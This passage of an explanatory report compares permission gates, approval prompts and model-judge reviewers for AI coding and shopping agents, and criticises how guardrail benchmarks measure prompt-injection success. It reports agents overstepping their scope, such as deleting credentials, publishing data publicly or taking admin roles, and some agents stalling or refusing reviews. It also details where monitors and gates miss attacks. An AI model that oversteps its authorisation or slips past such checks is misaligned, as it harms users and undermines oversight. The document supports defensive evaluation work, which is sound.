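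Many rules can't be written this exactly. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared security rules in CLAUDE.md files, where developers write instructions for the coding agent Claude Code, with the permission rules that Claude Code can enforce. An automatic classifier found a matching control for only 16.6% of the security rules, and human labels confirmed only about a third of those matches. For example, "Never commit secrets" depends on what a file contains, and permission patterns don't inspect file contents. A person or another model has to judge calls covered by such rules.

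### Labels that help a client decide when to ask

The annotations that an MCP server can attach to a tool include four yes-or-no labels. If the server leaves one out, the client should assume the default:

| Annotation | Default | What the default means | How a client can use the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | false | the tool may change something | skip confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | true | the change may destroy data | show a warning if true |
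| `idempotentHint` | false | repeating a call may have a further effect | retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | true | the tool may reach outside systems | check the output for untrusted content if true |

The defaults are cautious because a missing label gives the client no information, and an unnecessary question usually does less harm than an unreviewed deletion. They suit `issue_refund`, which makes a final payment through an outside system and pays again if the agent repeats the call. They suit the order lookup less well, because without `readOnlyHint: true` a strict client would ask an employee to approve every lookup.

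A label from an untrusted server may be false, so a client can't rely on it to skip asking for approval. The client can more safely accept a label that calls for caution, since a false one causes at most an unnecessary approval request. For example, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, always requires approval for a tool labelled destructive, even if the tool is also labelled read-only.

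The Model Context Protocol blog reported in March 2026 that many servers omit the labels and that most clients treat the installation of a server as sufficient evidence of trust. A harness could have a model label the tools instead, but the model would still rely on the server's own descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 label 120 tools whose descriptions were honest. In a simulation where the user had banned a type of action, the resulting labels let through 14% of the tools that should have been blocked.

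A label on one tool can't show what an agent could do by combining that tool with others. The developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. An email search is much riskier in a session that combines all three than on its own. Several proposed labels would help clients spot these combinations. Two proposals were drafts in March 2026. One, co-written by GitHub and OpenAI, covers trust and sensitivity labels, and the other covers a broader set of governance labels. Three narrower ideas, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at the earlier proposal stage.

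Another draft, called tool resolution, would let the client request labels from the server for a specific call. A tool that can both read and delete files could then go without the destructive label when it only reads. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol page for the group discussing annotations still listed tool resolution and the trust labels as drafts.

### What coding agents ask about

Most deployed agents ask about single commands or calls, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which examined 15 systems. Coding agents let users change how often this happens by choosing a permission mode. These are the modes in Claude Code, as Anthropic documents them:

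| Mode | What happens to the agent's actions |
|---|---|
| Manual | the user approves most edits, commands and network access |
| `acceptEdits` | file edits in the working directory run without a question |
| Plan | the agent explores and proposes a plan, and normally can't edit until the user approves it |
| Auto | a second model reviews the actions that rules don't settle |
| `dontAsk` | the harness denies anything that would need a question |
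| `bypassPermissions` | nearly everything runs without a question |

A deny rule blocks matching calls in every mode. Codex separates two settings that these modes partly combine. Its sandbox determines which files and networks a command can reach, and its approval policy determines when the agent must ask to exceed those limits.

Sandboxing reduces the number of permission prompts without requiring a person or another model to judge each call. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported 84% fewer prompts in internal use after the company limited which directories and servers Claude Code's commands could reach. Commands could run without approval inside those limits, and Claude Code asked the user only when a command needed to go outside them.

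### How carefully do people review calls?

Anthropic's early report *How we built Claude Code auto mode* found that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 they accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to its individual commands.

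In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic review, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own systems. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that auto mode works.

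*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver as well as tiredness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the command.

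Yan found that most people don't use standing rules to avoid answering the same question repeatedly. In the study, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group decided whether to approve each action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of these rules, which left most decisions for later.

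The group with standing rules blocked 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 60% for the group that reviewed everything. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that ran under standing rules. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group alone. Approving such an action also isn't necessarily a mistake, since a traveller may be glad to have an airport lounge pass they never asked for.

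### What should an approval request show?

A reviewer can't catch a problem that isn't visible in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then asks to send that file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows where the file's contents came from.

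Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions about such requests, with 20 people using each of four designs:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's restriction and a full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
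| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last design described the combined effect in one statement linked to the evidence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Its adjusted advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain because the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The evidence for showing more facts is stronger. Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, while real reviewers see far fewer bad requests and may be less alert.

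For the €120 refund, the shop's harness could show an employee this:

```text
Refund €120.00 on order A-1042?
Customer's complaint: lamp arrived broken
Price of lamp: €40.00
Order total: €125.00    Already refunded: €0.00
This payment cannot be reversed.
```

The prices should come from the order database, because the agent's summary may contain the mistake that the employee needs to catch. The last line is included because *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. The request also has to go to someone with authority over the money, so the customer can't approve it.

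Approval should apply only to the call the reviewer saw. The gate can store the tool's name and exact arguments with the approval, compare them with the call just before it runs, and cancel the approval once the call runs. An approval for €40 then can't cover €400 or a second €40. Similarly, if a hook (a script that runs at set points in the harness) changes a call after a server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the call.

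Comparing the arguments isn't always enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code the script contains. The gate would need to show the reviewer that code and store a fingerprint of the file, so that a later edit cancels the approval.

### Handing the review to a model

A model judge is a separate model that reviews a proposed call before it runs. In Claude Code's auto mode, exact rules settle some calls first, and the harness allows read-only actions and most edits in the working directory. The judge reviews nearly everything else. It receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's CLAUDE.md file. The harness removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the judge to a bad decision, and tool results because they might contain planted instructions.

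The judge works in two stages to save time and money. In the first stage, it gives a one-word answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags the call, it reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real calls that should have passed, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the full process let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the true rate for the full process could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

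In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Codex's judge reviews only calls that need approval, such as requests to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The judge reviewed 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In synthetic tests, the judge caught 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved.

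An independent test produced much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Claude Code's judge approved 54% of the actions that went beyond what the task permitted and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. The corresponding figures were 93% and 10% for Codex, and 80% and 31% for Qwen Code.

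The results differ largely because the requests in this benchmark were deliberately vague. One user asked for old test files to be deleted, without saying that only their own files could go. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. Yang and colleagues added a sentence with the missing rules to each request and had the judges review those 132 actions and the permitted ones again:

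| Judge | Forbidden actions approved, original → rules stated | Permitted actions blocked, original → rules stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Replacing the judges with stronger models didn't have this effect. For Codex and Qwen Code, it didn't reduce misses. For Claude Code, misses fell only because the stronger model refused to complete any of the second-stage reviews, and the harness treats a refusal as a block. When the agents themselves received the stated rules and repeated the tasks, none of them proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. These are best-case figures because the added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they left nothing out. Even so, stating what the agent may touch seems to help more than using a stronger judge.

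Once the rules were explicit, the judge's accuracy also depended on what it was shown. A command to cancel a job may contain only a job number, and the owner's name may appear only in an earlier tool result. In a test with ten model settings, judges missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. Claude Code hides tool results from its judge to protect against text planted in them, and therefore makes this kind of mistake harder to catch.

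With the rules stated, Codex's judge rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk. It still approved 16 of them, mostly because they seemed small or reversible. Small or reversible actions can still be unauthorised. Ordinary code could prevent these approvals by denying every call that the judge rates as poorly authorised, whatever the risk.

Each review adds a model call, and the action has to wait for the result. On accounts billed by usage, Claude Code's reviews can add to the bill, since each one includes part of the conversation as well as the proposed call. Both products block a call if the judge gives no verdict. Claude Code normally goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

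### Why most alarms are false

A judge with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm, because bad calls are rare. Suppose one call in 1,000 is bad, and the judge catches 90% of bad calls and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. For every 1,000 calls, it will on average flag

1 × 0.90 = 0.9 bad calls

999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 good calls

That makes about 11 flags, of which about one is correct. With the error rates Anthropic measured, 17% and 0.4%, there would be about five flags, and still only about one would be correct.

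If the shop sends all 11 flags to an employee, approving will nearly always be correct, and that teaches people to approve without looking. An employee as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would refuse only 13.6% of the bad calls that the judge flagged. Together, the judge and the employee would stop 0.90 × 0.136, or about 12%, of bad calls, whereas the judge alone could block 90%. The problem was milder in a third group in Yan's study, where a model correctly sent participants all seven actions that went beyond the task, and the participants approved 46% of these.

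The alternative is to block flagged calls and tell the agent why, so that it can try something else, as Claude Code and Codex do. After a false alarm, the agent then usually just has to make another attempt. But if the blocked call was a refund that was due, and there is no other way to pay it, the customer goes without their money until someone notices.

Exact rules can increase the share of flags that are correct by clearing safe calls before the judge sees them. If rules clear 900 harmless lookups of the 1,000 calls, the judge reviews 99 good calls and one bad one. At the same error rates, it raises about two flags, about half of them correct. The remaining calls are harder to judge, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

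### Judgement or fixed rules?

Supporters of model judges argue that nobody can write a rule in advance for every bad call. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. Both agents had legitimate access to the tools they used. The judge blocked their actions because they didn't match what the user wanted, which a list of permitted commands can't express.

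People also weaken fixed rules when the rules get in their way. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every command that starts the Python interpreter, which can do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such rules so that the commands still go to the judge.

A judge model offers no guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues concede that their system "sacrifices determinism for expressivity", and testers found cases in which it could be misled. A judge can also lose track of a user's instructions. If a user tells Claude Code not to publish anything, the judge rereads that instruction in the conversation at each check, but the instruction may disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule when the user needs a hard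 guarantee. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026), the company also argues that prompts and model safeguards can't ensure safety without fixed limits on files, networks and the execution environment.

The shop can use both fixed rules and a judge if the judge can only refuse refunds. Code first blocks any refund larger than what is left of the order total. The judge then compares the refunds that pass with the complaints. It can refuse a €120 refund for a €40 lamp, but it can't approve a €5,000 refund that the code has blocked. If the judge makes a mistake or someone deceives it, the shop loses at most what the fixed rules allow.

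## How far can the measured success of guardrails be trusted?

Suppose a vendor tells the shop that only 1% of attacks succeed against agents that use its gate. That figure is the product of two others:

attack success rate = m × g

Here m is the share of attacks in which the model proposes the calls the attacker needs, and g is the share of those attacks that the gate lets through. Attacks succeed 1% of the time if the model proposes the calls in 2% of attacks and the gate lets half of those through, or if the model proposes them in half of all attacks and the gate lets 2% of those through. If the shop later switches to a cheaper model that is easier to fool, up to half of all attacks could succeed with the first gate, but no more than 2% with the second.

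### Was there anything to prevent?

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks tool calls on a separate machine, using rules that the agent cannot read or change. Kodathala tested it with two current models on 20 of AgentDojo's banking cases. The most important rule allowed payments only to known payees.

| Model and guardrail | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack |
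|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, none | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5, gateway | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, none | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, gateway | 0% | 80% | 40% |

No attack succeeded even without the gateway, so the test couldn't show that the gateway made either agent safer. It did show a drawback, because the gateway blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

Twenty cases are too few to reliably estimate how often attacks succeed or how much the guardrail interferes with ordinary tasks. If 14% of such attacks could succeed, a set of 20 would still contain no successes about one time in 20. The effect on ordinary tasks is just as uncertain. A single blocked payment lowered the completion rate by 20 points, which implies that the test had only five different ordinary tasks.

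The zeros also leave out some attempts. The gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including two password changes. The models may have behaved differently from run to run, or similar calls may have failed AgentDojo's strict check when the gateway was off. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that a transfer to the wrong account counts as a failed attack under this check, even if the agent was trying to do what the attacker wanted.

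An agent can also resist attacks by doing very little. Fable 5 completed none of the users' tasks under attack, with or without the gateway, and Kodathala doesn't explain why. In trials for *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but the agent often put off payments when the request left out details. The researchers therefore used a prompt that told the agent it had enough information to act.

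A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs shows how much the success of attacks depends on the model. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With permission checks switched off, an average of 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. None succeeded in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model reviews risky calls. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. Fewer attacks succeeded against Claude Code with its guardrail on, but the Codex result is stronger evidence that a guardrail works, because almost no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models even without auto mode.

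### Is the test hard enough?

In another of Kodathala's experiments, 15 models each faced up to eight attack scenarios. Among the models that faced all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway, no attack succeeded. As Kodathala acknowledges, this was certain in advance, because every scenario needed a tool that the gateway's rules denied to the person making the request.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, argue that a simple filter is enough to saturate the public benchmarks. Their filter uses a model to rewrite each tool result, removing suspected instructions before the agent reads it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 57.7% to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.0% to 74.1%. They attribute such perfect scores partly to weak attacks in the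 benchmarks.

They also found faults in the scoring. In some AgentDojo cases, the planted text overwrites data that the user's task needs, so the agent can't finish the task even if it resists the attack. This makes agents look less useful under attack than they are. Agent Security Bench counts any use of an attacker's tool as a successful attack, even if the tool does something harmless, which makes guardrails look less effective than they are.

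A crude guardrail can also score well when a benchmark's tasks are simple. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) warns of a "false sense of security" when a guardrail lowers the attack success rate through blunt refusals and the benchmark has few tasks in which the agent must act on what it finds. Such filters can remove harmless text that the agent needs. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoDojo* that one filter reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4% with no attacker present.

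Defences also generally look weaker against attacks adapted to them than against a benchmark's fixed attacks.

The mix of tasks also affects the result. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's requests by how much they left open. With GPT-4o-mini and no guardrail, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the request specified everything, such as a change to a given address. The rate was 63.9% when the agent had to find some details itself, such as the amount of a bill, and 87.5% when the request left the action itself open, as in "do all the tasks on my to-do list".

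Only 24 of the 389 cases were of this last kind, so they barely affect the benchmark's average. Because there were so few, the 87.5% is also less certain than the other two figures. The average would probably be too optimistic for a shop whose manager tells the agent to "sort out the open complaints".

### Testing the gate as if the model had already failed

Researchers can separate the gate's effect from the model's by assuming that an attacker already controls the model. A script proposes the attacker's calls every time, so m is 1 and the attack success rate depends only on the gate.

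*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applies this method using seL4, a small operating system kernel with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Each agent runs in its own compartment and can call a function only if the kernel has given it access. For a single agent, this amounts to a list of allowed tools that is very hard to bypass.

Alhindi first ran a gpt-4o-mini agent three times on each of 249 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking and Slack environments. Limiting the agent to the functions its task needed cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack required. The script succeeded in 248 cases without limits. When the limits were applied, the kernel blocked 181 of these attacks and the other 67 succeeded. About 27% of attacks could therefore succeed if a model made every call they required,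 compared with 7% in the test with gpt-4o-mini.

Luck also contributed to the fall from 48% to 7%, so that fall overstates the kernel's effect. Of the 358 attacks that had succeeded against the ordinary agent without limits, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a function the attack needed, and 35 succeeded again. The other 90 failed without such a refusal, for example because the model happened not to follow the planted text that time.

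All 67 of the script's successful attacks used only functions that the user's task needed. No list of allowed tools can block such attacks, however strictly the kernel enforces the list. Even the 73% is a best case, because Alhindi took each list of functions from the benchmark's own solutions. The proofs also don't cover the prototype, which was a debug build on emulated hardware.

When nobody attacked, the ordinary agent completed 58% of tasks with the limits and 68% without them. Alhindi reports that this difference is not statistically significant, but a test with 37 different tasks could easily miss a real loss of ten percentage points.

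Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tested a different kind of gate in a similar way. It groups calls into types of action and can forbid combinations, such as reading private data and then sending something outside. It can also block actions that don't fit the declared task. In 609 AgentDojo cases, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one:

| What the attack tried to do | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate |
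|---|---|---|
| Send data or money to an outsider | 75% to 100%, depending on the environment | 0% |
| Delete something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Change or add something, such as a calendar event | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks got past the gate. Fourteen used a type of action that the user's task also needed, and the other four used a combination that Muruaga had not forbidden. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, removing just one forbidden pair from the rules raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of InjecAgent's attacks other than data theft succeeded, because they did their harm in a single permitted step.

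An attack can fail without a gate even when the call is inserted. AgentDojo scored the attempt to remove a Slack user as a failure every time, even with no gate, so that attack's zero success rate with the gate is no evidence that the gate protects against it.

Muruaga also compared this gate with Progent, which checks argument values. The comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and hand-written policies for Progent. No attack succeeded against either system. The agent completed slightly more tasks with Progent, but the average difference of 1.6 points was within the two-point margin that Muruaga had set in advance for treating the systems as equivalent.

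This comparison doesn't show that the two gates are equally secure, because the model could also resist the attacks itself, which probably contributed to the zero result. When Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly, 12.5% of attempts to change a scheduled payment got past Muruaga's gate. Testing both gates with the same directly inserted calls would be more informative. Muruaga also used an older version of Progent, without the solver that holds new permissions for approval.

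Testing a gate under assumed compromise shows how much the shop would depend on its model's resistance to attack. If a gate lets through 27% of the calls an attacker wants, the shop has good reason to keep a model that rarely makes them. The test can't show how often attacks will succeed in practice, because it deliberately ignores that resistance. It isn't a worst case either, because Muruaga's inserted call didn't change in response to a refusal, and a determined attacker might try something else.

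### What the score leaves out

A test can also miss harm because of what it counts. Alhindi built a team of five agents that pays a company's suppliers, and planted a note in an email asking for a change to a supplier's bank account. In 7 of 40 runs, an agent changed the account in the bank's list of payees. The attacker received no money in those runs because another agent had already approved the invoices with the old account. A test that counted only stolen payments would have recorded all 40 attacks as failures, although in those 7 runs the next payment to the supplier would have gone to the wrong account.

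A guardrail may still allow unauthorised calls that no attack in the test tries. Sharma and colleagues' leakage score measures this, but few other studies do anything similar.

Attack benchmarks also don't measure misuse that happens without an attacker. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 scenarios in which a harmless request gives a coding agent an opportunity to do more than the user wanted. In one, the user asks it to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production credentials. A separate record of the agent's actions shows whether it deleted the credentials as well.

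In about 7,500 runs by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all with permissive settings, went too far in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing and so needs someone to answer, went too far in 0.2% to 4.5%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across these harnesses, so the choice of harness can matter more than the choice of model. These rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only scenarios that could distinguish cautious agents from reckless ones.

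Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code never overstepped when each request stated what it was allowed to touch. When they removed only that statement, the rate of overstepping rose to 17.1%. A benchmark that states the limits in every request will therefore make agents look safer than they are with users who don't state them.

However, agents don't always keep to stated limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) gave agents 30 security-testing tasks that they could complete only by going beyond the stated scope. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within the scope 35.6 percentage points more often than Sonnet 4.6, and was also more capable. This is encouraging for newer models, but the benchmark measures whether agents stay within the scope on their own. It doesn't test whether a gate would stop them when they don't.

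### Results from real use

There is more published evidence on Claude Code's auto mode than on most deployed gates, but the results vary widely. Auto mode missed 17% of bad actions in Anthropic's small sample and 54% in Yang and colleagues' tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports a miss rate of 81.0%, again with deliberately ambiguous requests, which don't represent ordinary work.

The 81.0% also includes actions that the reviewing model never saw, because 93 of the 253 actions in the test didn't reach it. But the model missed 70.3% of the bad actions it did review, so the unreviewed ones explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's figure. Kodathala observed a more extreme case of calls escaping review in tests with two agent programs. When their built-in file and command tools were left on, the agent's model used those, and the gateway never received the calls.

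Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged. It labeled 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as involving serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database.

This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier projects. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. Every session had already been through a filter for suspicious activity, so the figures don't show how often serious harm occurs in ordinary sessions.

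Other deployment figures are harder to interpret as evidence of safety. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as a sign that auto mode is working, but some of the blocks may have been false alarms. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This reduces the burden on users, but the figure doesn't measure whether the agent did less harm.

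Researchers often leave the burden of approving actions out of their tests or simulate an ideal user. Muruaga's gate lowered task completion by 13.9 points when it denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. A real person would need time to answer and might not read carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, only 31.8% of participants said they check which file a request names.

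Published delays also cover different parts of the process. Kodathala's gateway takes at most 0.03 milliseconds to decide, and Muruaga's takes 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases on an otherwise idle computer. These times exclude network delays and any extra steps the agent takes after a refusal. The times reported for Sapien cover whole tasks, including writing each policy.

### What should a study report?

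The shop can compare two guardrails fairly only if the studies behind them report the same things:

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Attack success without the guardrail, with the same model and cases | The protection may come from the model |
| Attack success with the attacker's calls inserted directly | A cautious model can hide a weak gate |
| Ordinary tasks completed with and without the guardrail | A gate that blocks nearly everything looks secure |
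| Number of different tasks and attacks, with margins of error | One task can shift the result by 20 points |
| Who wrote the rules, and whether they had seen the test cases | The rules may work only on that benchmark |
| Harmful calls that the rules permit or the gate never checks | Luck can look like protection |
| Mistakes and overreach under realistically vague requests | The result covers only attackers |
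| Approval requests and extra time per task | The burden on users stays hidden |
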